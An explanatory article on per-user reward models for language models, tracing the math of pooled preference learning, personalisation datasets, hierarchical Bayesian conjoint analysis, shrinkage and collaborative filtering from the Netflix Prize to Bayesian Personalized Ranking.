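# Per-user reward models: user embeddings, shared reward functions and low-rank adapters

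## Reward models and why one score for everyone can fail

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers train it on records of human choices, then use its scores to shape what a language model writes. Reward models usually give a response the same score for every reader. In a per-user reward model, the score depends on the reader. Most of the parameters are shared by everyone, and a small part of the model, such as a short vector of numbers or a written description, is specific to each person. Researchers have built per-user reward models for language models since about 2023, borrowing a good deal from statisticians who model consumer choice and engineers who build recommender systems, who had long estimated individual tastes from a few observations per person.

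### From choices to scores

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the standard three-step procedure to summaries of Reddit posts. First, people picked the better of two summaries of the same post, and each recorded choice is called a comparison. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict these choices. Finally, they trained the policy, the language model that writes the summaries, to produce text that the reward model scores highly.

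The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the first response has reward 1.5 and the second 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula predicts that people pick the first 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Because only differences matter, adding ten to every reward would change none of these probabilities. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues shift their scores so that the human-written summaries average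 zero.

The network itself is a pretrained language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. For each comparison, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked the first response and 1.31 if they picked the second, so a surprising choice changes the parameters more than an expected one. The sum of the losses over all comparisons is the negative log-likelihood of the data, and minimising it finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

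There are two common ways to use the scores. One is reinforcement learning, in which the policy $\pi$ generates responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score, $\beta \log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)]$, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting point $\pi_0$. The penalty guards against over-optimisation. When they optimised harder against an early reward model, its scores stopped matching their labellers' preferences and eventually became negatively correlated with them. The other way is best-of-n, which samples $n$ responses, scores them all and keeps the top one. This takes more computing per answer but leaves the policy unchanged, which is convenient if each user has a different reward function.

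### What pooling does to disagreement

This loss does not record who made each choice. If a thousand people contribute comparisons, it sums over them as though one person had made them all, which produces a population model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, call this assumption preference uniformity and work out what follows when it is false.

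Take one pair of responses to one prompt, and suppose that $k$ of $n$ people choose the first. Write $p$ for the model's probability that the first response wins. The total loss on this pair is

$$-k \log p - (n-k)\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p = k/n$. The pooled model reproduces the vote share. If 70 people in 100 choose the first response, the fitted probability is 0.70 and the reward gap is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Anyone who then uses the scores to select a response will select the majority's favourite every time, and for this reason Li and colleagues describe the pooled model as equivalent to majority voting.

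The result is exact only for a model flexible enough to fit each pair separately. In practice, most pairs have a single vote and the network has to generalise from similar prompts and responses, so it approximates a smoothed vote share over similar comparisons. The votes also come from whoever happened to do the labelling, and people who label more have more influence.

The pooled probability is least accurate for users in the minority. If 80% of users choose the first response with probability 0.9 and the other 20% choose it with probability 0.2, the pooled probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. This is 0.14 below the majority's true probability and 0.56 above the minority's. If the majority grows to 95%, the error for the minority grows to about 0.67. Li and colleagues prove that the smaller group always has the larger error, and that this error increases with the size of the majority.

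A single score for everyone fails more people when preferences are more evenly split. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subjective question on which 51% of the audience prefers one response and 49% the other. Always giving the first response leaves 49% of people with the one they like less. Sampling the two responses in proportion to their popularity gives everyone the response they like less about half the time.

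Barreto and colleagues, who go on to build a per-user model out of shared reward features, turn the example into a game. Let $z(h)$ be the probability that user $h$ prefers the first response. A player picks a response and earns a point if the user prefers it. If the player has to pick before the user is drawn, the best strategy is to follow the average. If the player picks afterwards, the best strategy is to follow that user's own leaning. The expected earnings satisfy

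$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z(h),\, 1-z(h))\big] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}[z(h)],\, 1-\mathbb{E}[z(h)]\big),$$

with the late choice on the left and the early choice on the right. It is easy to see why: a player who picks late can always ignore the user and play the early strategy. The two sides are equal when all users lean the same way, even if some lean much more strongly than others. Choosing late pays only when there are people on both sides of one half.

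A 51-to-49 vote does not reveal which situation holds, because very different populations produce it:

| Population | Choose before | Choose after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the first response with probability 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 51% of users pick it with probability 0.9, 49% with probability 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 51% of users always pick it, 49% never do | 0.51 | 1.00 |

A pooled model assigns nearly the same reward gap, 0.03 to 0.04, in all three cases, even though the potential gain from personalisation ranges from zero to almost half of all choices. The inequality also assumes that $z(h)$ is known. A real per-user model has to estimate $z(h)$, often from a handful of comparisons, and if the estimate is bad enough, the model will do worse than the majority vote.

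### Telling taste from noise

The first row of the table is pure noise, so no model can personalise it. Noise is variation within one person's choices, from causes such as haste or two responses being about equally good. Two people really disagree if they would tend to prefer different responses when each made the same choice many times.

Preference data is noisy. In the Reddit project, labellers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed among themselves about as often. After the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Most of their original disagreement probably came from the difficulty of the comparisons rather than differences in taste, although people who discuss a choice may also persuade each other.

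A more direct test is to ask the same person twice. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 people converse with four language models side by side, then both rate the four conversations from 0 to 100 and rank them. People ranked their highest-rated model first in only 68.8% of trials, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the mismatch may come from the change of format, so the figure doesn't measure noise alone, but both answers came in the same sitting and concerned the same conversations, so tastes had no time to change.

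Standards do change over longer periods. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous language models, and included only models whose versions had stayed fixed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose by 1.9 percentage points a month within the same voter. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. This supports learning from comparisons rather than from absolute ratings, but the result is an average over many voters and does not establish that any one person's tastes stay the same.

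If each person votes on only one pair of responses, the votes don't show whether a disagreement reflects taste or noise. Someone who repeatedly prefers the shorter response against the majority has a taste that a model can use to predict their next choice, whereas random departures from the majority contain no pattern to learn. A dataset for per-user reward models therefore needs to link each choice to a person and include several choices from each.

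### Seen users, unseen users and two measures of success

A per-user reward model should predict the choices of both seen and unseen users. Seen users are the people whose comparisons helped train the shared parts of the model, and it is tested on their choices for new prompts. Unseen users arrive after that training and supply a few comparisons, which are used to fit only their personal part of the model. It is then tested on choices of theirs that were held back from training. The terms come from *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025); Barreto and colleagues call the two abilities intra-user and inter-user generalisation. Predicting the choices of unseen users matters more for a product that keeps gaining customers, and a model that does well on seen users may not do well on unseen ones.

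In both cases the usual score is pairwise accuracy. For user $i$ with reward function $r_i$ and a set $D_i$ of held-out comparisons, it is

$$\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\in D_i} \mathbf{1}\big[r_i(x,y_c) > r_i(x,y_r)\big],$$

the share of comparisons in which the model scores the chosen response higher. Guessing gives 50%. The size of the reward gap plays no part, only its sign.

Noise in people's choices limits how accurate a reward model can be. If a person picks the response they prefer 80% of the time, a model can predict at most 80% of their picks on average. Accuracies that look poor can therefore be close to the best available. On summaries of news articles, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues matched labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, while the labellers matched each other 66.9% of the time. Agreement between people is a reasonable benchmark for a population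 model, but a per-user model could in principle exceed it, to the extent that people disagree because their tastes differ.

Accuracy measures how good the reward model is, but researchers usually evaluate the policy by its win rate, the share of cases in which a judge prefers its response to a rival's. In the Reddit study, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. Measuring a win rate requires new judgements of newly written text. As Bose and colleagues point out, the people behind an existing dataset are not available to give them, so experimenters often use another language model as the judge. That model's judgements may not match a particular person's. High reward-model accuracy does not guarantee a good policy either,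 because the policy can exploit errors in the reward model that did not appear in the held-out comparisons.

### The data

Stiennon and colleagues released Reddit TLDR, a set of 64,832 summary comparisons. It is an odd dataset for studying individual taste, because the researchers trained all their labellers to a common standard and dismissed the weakest performers. But it includes worker identifiers and many comparisons per worker. Bose and colleagues use the 40 workers with at least 50 annotations, treating 20 as seen users and 20 as unseen.

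**PRISM** (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) has much more room for disagreement. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Many of the conversations were about personal values or controversial subjects. Participants rated the responses from 1 to 100, and researchers convert these ratings into comparisons. Because participants wrote their own prompts, two people almost never judged the same pair of responses, so it can be hard to tell whether their ratings differ because of taste or topic.

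The **Community Alignment** dataset addresses that problem and the lack of variety in the responses people compare. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that language models tend to give similar answers, which hides disagreement. For example, people can't show that they prefer a religious message of condolence if every option is secular. Four responses drawn from a model in the ordinary way included one that leaned towards traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking the model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. The researchers used that method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries, with a median of 67 per person. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

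**Chatbot Arena** (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is far larger, with over 3 million votes according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), but it has little data on each user. It identifies voters by network address, so a household can count as one user. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) started with 33,000 conversations by 13,383 users. They kept only users with at least five comparisons, and only prompts and pairs on which tastes might plausibly differ, which left 131 users.

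**PersonalLLM** has no people in it at all. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, collected eight responses to each of 10,402 prompts and scored them with ten existing reward models. A simulated user is a weighted average of the ten,

$$R^i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w^i_b \, RM_b(x,y),$$

with random weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that sum to one. A single parameter $\alpha$ controls the variety. When it is very small, each user is close to a copy of one reward model; when it is large, all users are much alike. Zollo and colleagues present these users as a testing ground and do not claim that they resemble real people. Their choices follow directly from the scores, without the noise of human judgement, and their tastes are by construction mixtures of ten fixed reward functions, which favours any method that assumes the same form.

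## Hierarchical Bayesian choice models, 1990s to 2012

By the mid-1990s, market researchers could estimate one person's tastes from a dozen or so answers. They used conjoint analysis, a survey method that entered marketing in the early 1970s. The researcher describes a product by its attributes, asks people to judge hypothetical versions of it, and estimates how much each attribute level adds to the product's appeal, which is called the level's part-worth. In early studies, people rated or ranked the products. In choice-based conjoint analysis, they pick one from a small set, which produces the kind of comparisons that reward models learn from.

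Each respondent gave too few answers to estimate individual preferences well. Allenby, Rossi and McCulloch (2005) recall in *Hierarchical Bayes Models* that a typical study used 16 answers per respondent to estimate 16 part-worths, which made the individual estimates extremely inaccurate. Longer questionnaires lower the response rate and may distort the answers. The alternative was to pool all respondents and report average part-worths, as in the population model of the previous section.

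Lenk, DeSarbo and colleagues (1996), in *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*, randomly deleted answers from a study in which people had evaluated a full set of product profiles, then estimated each person's part-worths from the remaining answers. Their method used information from the other respondents to recover individual part-worths even when a person had too few answers left for ordinary least squares to give an estimate.

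### Two levels, estimated together

A hierarchical model has one level for the person and one for the population. Lenk and colleagues used a linear regression at the first level, because their respondents evaluated one product at a time. For choices, the first level is a logit model. Let $x_a$ and $x_b$ list the attributes of two products and $w_i$ the part-worths of person $i$. Then

$$P(i \text{ picks } a \text{ over } b) = \sigma\big((x_a-x_b)^\top w_i\big), \qquad w_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, V).$$

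The left-hand equation is the Bradley–Terry model with reward $x^\top w_i$. The right-hand equation describes the population, with each person's part-worths drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $V$. The diagonal entries of $V$ measure how much people differ on each attribute, and the other entries measure how their tastes for different attributes vary together.

The computer estimates $\mu$ and $V$ along with the individual part-worths. It starts from a guess at $\mu$ and $V$ and draws plausible part-worths for each person, given that guess and the person's own answers. It then draws a plausible $\mu$ and $V$ given everyone's current part-worths, and repeats the two steps thousands of times. Once the distribution of the draws stabilizes, the average of the subsequent draws is the estimate, and their spread measures its uncertainty. This procedure, a form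 of Markov chain Monte Carlo, became practical in the early 1990s.

Allenby and colleagues illustrate the model with a regional bank that wanted to sell credit cards outside its home region. In telephone interviews, 946 of the bank's customers each made 13 to 17 choices between two cards that differed in only two attributes, such as interest rate and annual fee. No respondent compared cards on every attribute, so one person's answers could not determine all 14 of the model's part-worths.

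On average, an out-of-state bank lowered a card's utility by 3.6 and a low annual fee raised it by 4.0. But the variances across customers were 13.5 and 13.3, a standard deviation of about 3.7 for each, so the averages describe few customers well. The two part-worths also had a positive covariance of 8.5, which the model uses to estimate preferences a customer wasn't asked about. If a customer's answers put their part-worth for a low fee 5 points above average, their expected part-worth for an out-of-state bank rises by 5 × 8.5/13.3, or about 3.2.

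The covariance also changed the business advice. Based on average part-worths, a low interest rate made up for the out-of-state penalty slightly better than a low fee. But the low-fee card had a net utility above 10, the threshold for a strong preference, in 7.5% of the estimated distribution, compared with 4.5% for the low-interest card. A bank looking for customers with a strong preference for its card would therefore do better with the low fee.

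The estimates for individuals remained rough. For a respondent picked at random, the plausible values of several part-worths were spread widely around zero, and Allenby and colleagues warn that predictions from point estimates alone would be overconfident. A dozen choices are enough to move a person's estimates away from the population average in the right direction, but too few to estimate 14 part-worths precisely.

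Lenk and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed budget between people and questions. When everyone answers the same questions and people differ a lot relative to the noise in their answers, surveying more people and asking each of them fewer questions makes the population estimates more accurate. Estimating a particular customer's tastes still requires answers from that customer.

### The shrinkage formula

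The compromise between a person's own data and everyone else's is called partial pooling. It has an exact formula in a simple case, where person $i$ has a single taste $w_i$ and each observation equals $w_i$ plus normal noise with variance $s^2$. Tastes vary across people with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. After $n$ observations with average $\bar y$, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the data by the probability of the taste. Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the product is

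$$\frac{n(\bar y-w_i)^2}{2s^2}+\frac{(w_i-\mu)^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

The first term grows as $w_i$ moves away from the person's own average, and the second as it moves away from the population's. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat w_i=\mu+\frac{n}{n+s^2/\tau^2}\,(\bar y-\mu).$$

Suppose the population mean is 0.5, the between-person variance is 1, the noise variance is 4 and the personal average is 2. The ratio $s^2/\tau^2$ is then 4, so the population mean has the same weight as four observations.

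| Observations | Weight on personal average | Estimate | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 1.85 | 0.32 |

The shrunken estimate, which combines the personal average and the population mean, is more accurate on average than either. After four observations, its expected squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for each of the other two.

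If people do not differ, the between-person variance $\tau^2$ is zero, so the personal average gets no weight and the estimate is the population mean, however many observations there are. The estimate moves smoothly toward the population mean as $\tau^2$ shrinks. With $\tau^2 = 0.01$, the estimate after 36 observations is only 0.62, because a personal average of 2 is far more likely to be due to chance than to the person's taste.

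The model estimates $\tau^2$ from the data. Personal averages vary across people with variance $\tau^2+s^2/n$, so any variance beyond the noise, $s^2/n$, must reflect real differences. In the example, averages of four observations should have a variance of 2. If the observed variance were only 1, noise would account for all of it and the model would shrink everyone's estimate to the mean. Rossi and Allenby (2003), in *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing*, call this adaptive shrinkage and trace it to work by the statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris in the 1970s.

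There is no such neat formula for choices, but the population level matters even more than it does for numerical observations. Rossi and Allenby point out that many customers never choose some of the options, so their own data may not yield a finite estimate. For example, if a person picks the cheaper product five times out of five, the likelihood keeps rising as their taste for cheapness goes to infinity, where the model predicts that they will always choose the cheaper product. With a normal population of mean 0 and variance 1, the most probable value for this taste is 1.18, and the predicted chance that they pick the cheaper product next time is about 76%.

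### Ridge penalties

Machine-learning researchers often get the same effect by adding a penalty to the loss. A ridge penalty is a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters, and it discourages large values. Write person $i$'s weights as $w_i=\mu+\delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is their deviation from the average, and assume the deviations are independent across attributes with variance $\tau^2$. The density of $\delta_i$ is then proportional to $\exp(-\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2/2\tau^2)$. Multiplying it by the probability of the person's choices and taking the negative logarithm gives

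$$-\sum_j \log\sigma\big(\Delta_j^\top(\mu+\delta_i)\big)+\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2,$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the attributes of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one in comparison $j$. The first part is the usual reward-model loss and the second is a ridge penalty with coefficient $1/2\tau^2$. A variance of 1 corresponds to a coefficient of 0.5, and a variance of 0.01 to a coefficient of 50. Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser (2007), in *Optimization-Based and Machine-Learning Methods for Conjoint Analysis*, derive the version for ratings, where the loss is the sum of squared errors and the coefficient is $s^2/\tau^2$, the same ratio as in the shrinkage formula.

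The penalty has to apply to $\delta_i$ to pull each person's weights towards those of the average person. A penalty on $w_i$ would pull them towards zero, which means indifference to every attribute. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) applies the penalty to $\delta_i$ in its language-model method.

The equivalence holds only for the single most probable value. A ridge fit does not report how uncertain that value is, and its penalty coefficient must be chosen separately. Toubia and colleagues describe the usual method, cross-validation, which leaves out one question per respondent, fits the model to the rest and predicts the missing answers. It repeats this for every question and keeps the coefficient with the smallest total error. Evgeniou, Pontil and Toubia (2007), in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Modeling Consumer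 Heterogeneity in Conjoint Estimation*, built a full conjoint method on this principle. Like hierarchical Bayes, it shrinks each person's estimates towards the population mean, but by a different amount, so their accuracy also differs.

### When the population is not bell-shaped

The formula minimises the average error over the whole population, but its error is larger for unusual people. In the running example, if someone's true taste is three standard deviations above the mean, their personal average after four observations has an expected squared error of 1. The shrunken estimate falls 1.5 short on average and has an expected squared error of 2.5. A normal distribution has thin tails, so the model treats an extreme average mostly as noise. Rossi and Allenby consider this desirable in many applications but a drawback for anyone looking for new structure in the data.

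Clusters cause a related problem. Suppose half of all people have a taste of −2 and half +2. The mean is 0 and the variance is 4, so a normal distribution with these values peaks at a taste that nobody has. With this distribution as the prior and a noise variance of 4, one observation of 2 gives an estimate of 1. A model with two clusters would give an 88% chance that the person belongs to the upper one, and an estimate of 1.52. Rossi and Allenby note that shrinkage can be strong enough to hide the clusters completely, and they recommend a mixture of several normal distributions. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) uses such a mixture as the prior for users of language models.

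The practical importance of this is less clear. *Hierarchical Bayes versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models* (Andrews, Ansari and Currim, 2002) used simulated respondents to compare hierarchical Bayes with a finite mixture model, which assumes a small number of segments. The two recovered individual part-worths and predicted new ratings equally well, and hierarchical Bayes did well even when the true part-worths came from a mixture. This is plausible if each person answers enough questions, because the population distribution then has little weight in that person's estimate. In the two-cluster example, four observations averaging 2 already bring the normal model's estimate to 1.6.

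### Collaborative Gaussian processes

The conjoint model also assumes that utility is a weighted sum of attributes someone listed beforehand. Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning*, replaced the list with functions learned from everybody's choices. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, so evidence that a person likes one film also raises the estimate for films with similar features. For user $i$ and items $a$ and $b$, the strength of preference is

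$$g_i(a,b)=\sum_{d=1}^{D} w_{i,d}\,h_d(a,b),$$

and the user picks $a$ with probability $\Phi(g_i(a,b))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve much like the logistic. All users share the $D$ functions $h_d$, each of which has a Gaussian-process prior. Only the weights $w_{i,d}$ belong to the individual, and they have a normal prior. Each $h_d(a,b)$ behaves as a difference between two scores, so swapping the items flips its sign.

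Houlsby and colleagues compared the model with three others on 100 users, each with 15 to 30 training comparisons. The first fitted a separate Gaussian process to each user. The second, a hierarchical model, also gave each user their own function but learned a prior shared by all users. The third related users only through their known features. The table gives the percentage of held-out comparisons that each model got wrong.

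| Data | Separate | Hierarchical | User features | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 18.7 | 16.0 | 26.6 | 16.3 |
| Films | 21.7 | 16.8 | 30.2 | 16.6 |
| UK election results | 30.0 | 7.7 | 40.1 | 12.3 |
| Metals in Swiss soil | 18.1 | 15.3 | 25.4 | 15.3 |
| Synthetic | 22.6 | 17.5 | 15.7 | 18.0 |

Learning from other users reduced the error on every dataset, by about a quarter for films and an eighth for sushi. Only those two datasets record the tastes of individual people. The collaborative model was no more accurate than the hierarchical one overall, and clearly worse on the election data, but it trained in 2 to 12 seconds, while the hierarchical model took 15 to 23. The hierarchical model also needs another full Gaussian process for every user added. In *Scalable Collaborative Bayesian Preference Learning*, Khan, Ko and Seeger (2014) later fitted models of this family to about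 3 million observations.

Adding user features to the collaborative model increased its error on all four real datasets. Users' past choices predicted their preferences better than their features did, and Houlsby and colleagues conclude that users with similar features did not seem to have similar preferences.

They also used the model to choose which pairs to ask each user about. Their rule selects pairs for which the overall prediction is uncertain, but each plausible version of the user's preferences gives a confident prediction and these predictions disagree. Overall uncertainty is not enough, because the user may find the pair hard to decide, and the answer would then reveal little. In a second experiment with up to 1,000 users, those in the sushi and film tests each began with five comparisons and answered ten more. Choosing the ten by this rule instead of at random cut the collaborative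 model's error from 17.6% to 14.4% on sushi and from 19.5% to 16.3% on films.

Every user in these tests had contributed to the training data, so the tests did not measure how well the models predict unseen users' choices. The basic model's prior on the weights has mean zero, so it predicts 50% for every pair when a user has made no comparisons. The hierarchical conjoint model would instead start from the population's average taste. Both models depend on a numerical description of each item, such as a card's fee and interest rate or the features of a film. If people care about something the description leaves out, neither model can identify which new items have it.

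## Collaborative filtering and collaborative ranking, 2006 to 2015

Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will think of an item from other people's opinions of it. Unlike conjoint analysis, it doesn't require anyone to list the item's attributes in advance, because it works out from the data which items appeal to the same people. In October 2006, the film-rental company Netflix released about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers. The dataset was far larger than any that researchers had been able to use before, though almost 99% of the possible pairs of customer and film had no rating. Netflix offered a million dollars to whoever could predict held-back ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch.

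### Matrix factorization

The most successful single method in the contest gave every user and every film a short vector. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, who belonged to the team that won the prize that year, write the predicted rating of film $i$ by user $u$ as

$$\hat r_{ui}=\mu+b_u+b_i+q_i^\top p_u.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all ratings. The user offset $b_u$ measures how generous the user's ratings are, and the item offset $b_i$ measures how much people in general like the film. In their example, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 stars more than the average film, and Joe gives 0.3 stars less than the average user. The predicted rating is therefore $3.7 + 0.5 - 0.3 = 3.9$ stars, which does not depend on whether *Titanic* is Joe's kind of film.

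The last term adjusts the prediction for how well the film matches the user's tastes. Suppose the vectors have two entries, with $q_i=(1,-0.5)$ for *Titanic* and $p_u=(-0.6,0.4)$ for Joe. Their dot product is −0.6 − 0.2 = −0.8, so the prediction falls from 3.9 to 3.1. Real models used vectors with between 20 and 2,000 entries.

Training chooses the offsets and vectors that minimise the squared error on the known ratings plus a ridge penalty,

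$$\sum_{(u,i)}(r_{ui}-\hat r_{ui})^2+\lambda\big(\lVert p_u\rVert^2+\lVert q_i\rVert^2+b_u^2+b_i^2\big).$$

One way to do this is to go through the ratings one at a time. If Joe rates *Titanic* higher than predicted, the algorithm moves his vector and the film's slightly towards each other. Another is to hold all the film vectors fixed while solving for the user vectors, then do the reverse, and repeat until the vectors barely change.

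The algorithm receives no information about genre, but the dimensions it finds often make sense. In the Netflix data, the first dimension ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious films with strong female leads, and the second ran from mainstream productions to quirky independent ones. Some films had odd neighbours when only these two dimensions were considered. *Annie Hall* was next to *Citizen Kane*, for example, but the third dimension separated them.

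### How much the offsets supplied

The contest measured accuracy by root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual star ratings. The first four figures below come from *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012), which also reports the winning score. The other three come from *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009).

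| Prediction | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Overall mean | 1.1296 |
| User's own mean | 1.0688 |
| Film's mean | 1.0528 |
| Overall mean plus user and film offsets | 0.9841 |
| Offsets that vary over time | 0.9555 |
| The same, adjusted for how many films the user rated that day | 0.9278 |
| Best single factor model | 0.8762 |
| Winning combination of several hundred models | 0.8554 |

The first four figures come from a different test set from the rest, but Netflix split the sets at random, and predicting each film's mean rating gives almost the same error on both (1.0528 and 1.0540). Measured by squared error, the two simple offsets accounted for 57% of the winning team's improvement over predicting the overall mean. The most elaborate offsets accounted for 76% and comfortably beat Cinematch, which scored 0.9514. Yet Koren points out that offsets alone, however accurate, cannot produce personalised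 recommendations, because they contain no interaction between a user and a film.

The 76% probably includes some effect of taste. Koren found that most of the benefit of the daily rating count disappeared once the model also had user and film vectors. His explanation is that people who rate many films in one sitting mostly remember the ones they loved or hated, so the count carries some information about which films they chose to rate.

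For comparisons, the user offset is no help at all. If Joe is choosing between films $i$ and $j$, the difference in his predicted ratings is

$$(b_i-b_j)+(q_i-q_j)^\top p_u,$$

and $b_u$ has cancelled. About a quarter of the improvement in the Netflix contest came from adding the user offset to the film's mean, and all of it concerned how people use the star scale. What remains is $b_i-b_j$, which is the same for everyone and plays the role of a population reward model, and the product of the vectors, which is the only personal part. A per-user reward model can therefore look impressive next to a weak baseline simply because it has a better estimate of what everybody likes. The fair test is against a population model that someone has tuned just as carefully.

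### From ratings to comparisons

Pairwise comparisons avoid the star scale. Someone who gives three films 3, 4 and 5 stars and someone who gives them 1, 2 and 5 make the same three pairwise choices. *Rank Aggregation via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (2011) gives this as a reason to work with comparisons, because stretching the rating scale can change the rank of a ratings matrix but not the order of preference.

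Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2009), in *BPR*, short for Bayesian Personalized Ranking, combined matrix factorization with the logistic formula that reward models use. Their data consisted of purchases and similar behaviour, with no ratings. The usual approach was to code each purchase as 1 and everything else as 0, but the items a shop might recommend next are all among the zeros. A model flexible enough to fit such data perfectly would give every one of them the same score. Rendle and colleagues instead assumed that a user prefers each item they bought to each item they did not, and set

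$$P(i\succ_u j)=\sigma(s_{ui}-s_{uj}),\qquad s_{ui}=q_i^\top p_u.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a separate reward function for each user. With a normal prior, training again minimises the reward-model loss plus a ridge penalty, or equivalently maximises

$$\sum_{(u,i,j)}\log\sigma(s_{ui}-s_{uj})-\lambda\lVert\Theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\Theta$ contains all the user and item vectors. The algorithm repeatedly draws a random user, an item they bought and one they did not, and adjusts the three vectors involved.

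Rendle and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 customers of an online shop and on 10,000 Netflix users, where the task was to predict which films a person would rate. They removed one item from each user's history and measured how often the model scored it above items the user had never touched. They also calculated an upper limit for any ranking shared by all users, by fitting one to the test answers. On Netflix this limit was 0.88. A simple nearest-neighbour method beat it by a wide margin, and the models trained with BPR did better still.

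This is strong evidence that tastes in films differ in predictable ways. Popularity alone still reached 0.88, probably because many of the untouched films were obscure. Not buying something is also a weaker form of rejection than choosing the other of two responses on a screen, since the customer may never have heard of the item, while the person choosing has at least seen both responses.

### Predicting an unseen choice

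This small example shows how one person's choices can be predicted from other people's. Ana and Ben have each compared several films with film B, and their choices determined the vectors for both users and films. The vectors have two dimensions, which happen to correspond to humour and suspense. Film B is at (0, 0), A at (1, 0), C at (0, 1) and D at (1, 2). Ana's vector is (2, 0), so she cares only about humour, and Ben's is (0, 2).

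| Choice | Ana's score gap | Ben's score gap | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 2 | 0 | Picks A |
| C or B | 0 | 2 | Picks B |
| D or B | 2 | 4 | Not yet asked |

Cara is a new user, so we keep the film vectors fixed and fit only her vector, with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1. Her two choices give the vector (0.40, −0.40), so she seems to like humour and dislike suspense. D's score minus B's is 0.40 × 1 − 0.40 × 2 = −0.40, so the model predicts that she will pick B with probability 60%. If she had made each choice five times with the same result, her vector would be (1.18, −1.18) and the probability would be 76%.

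Ana and Ben both prefer D, and a model that averaged their scores would predict with 95% confidence that Cara does too. The factor model can predict the opposite because it uses Ana's and Ben's choices only to estimate the films' characteristics, and estimates Cara's tastes from her own choices.

The prior matters a lot with so little data. If the prior's mean were Ana and Ben's average vector, (1, 1), Cara's two choices would move her estimate only to (1.23, 0.40), and the model would still predict D, with probability 88%. D would be the safer guess if most people resembled Ana and Ben, but the wrong one for Cara if she really dislikes suspense.

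### How many comparisons are enough

The scores of all users for all items form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. If the table has rank $r$, every row is a weighted sum of the same $r$ rows, so each user needs only $r$ weights. Fitting a table with a strict limit on its rank is computationally intractable in general. Two groups therefore studied a convex substitute, which limits the sum of the table's singular values (its nuclear norm) and tends to produce tables of low rank.

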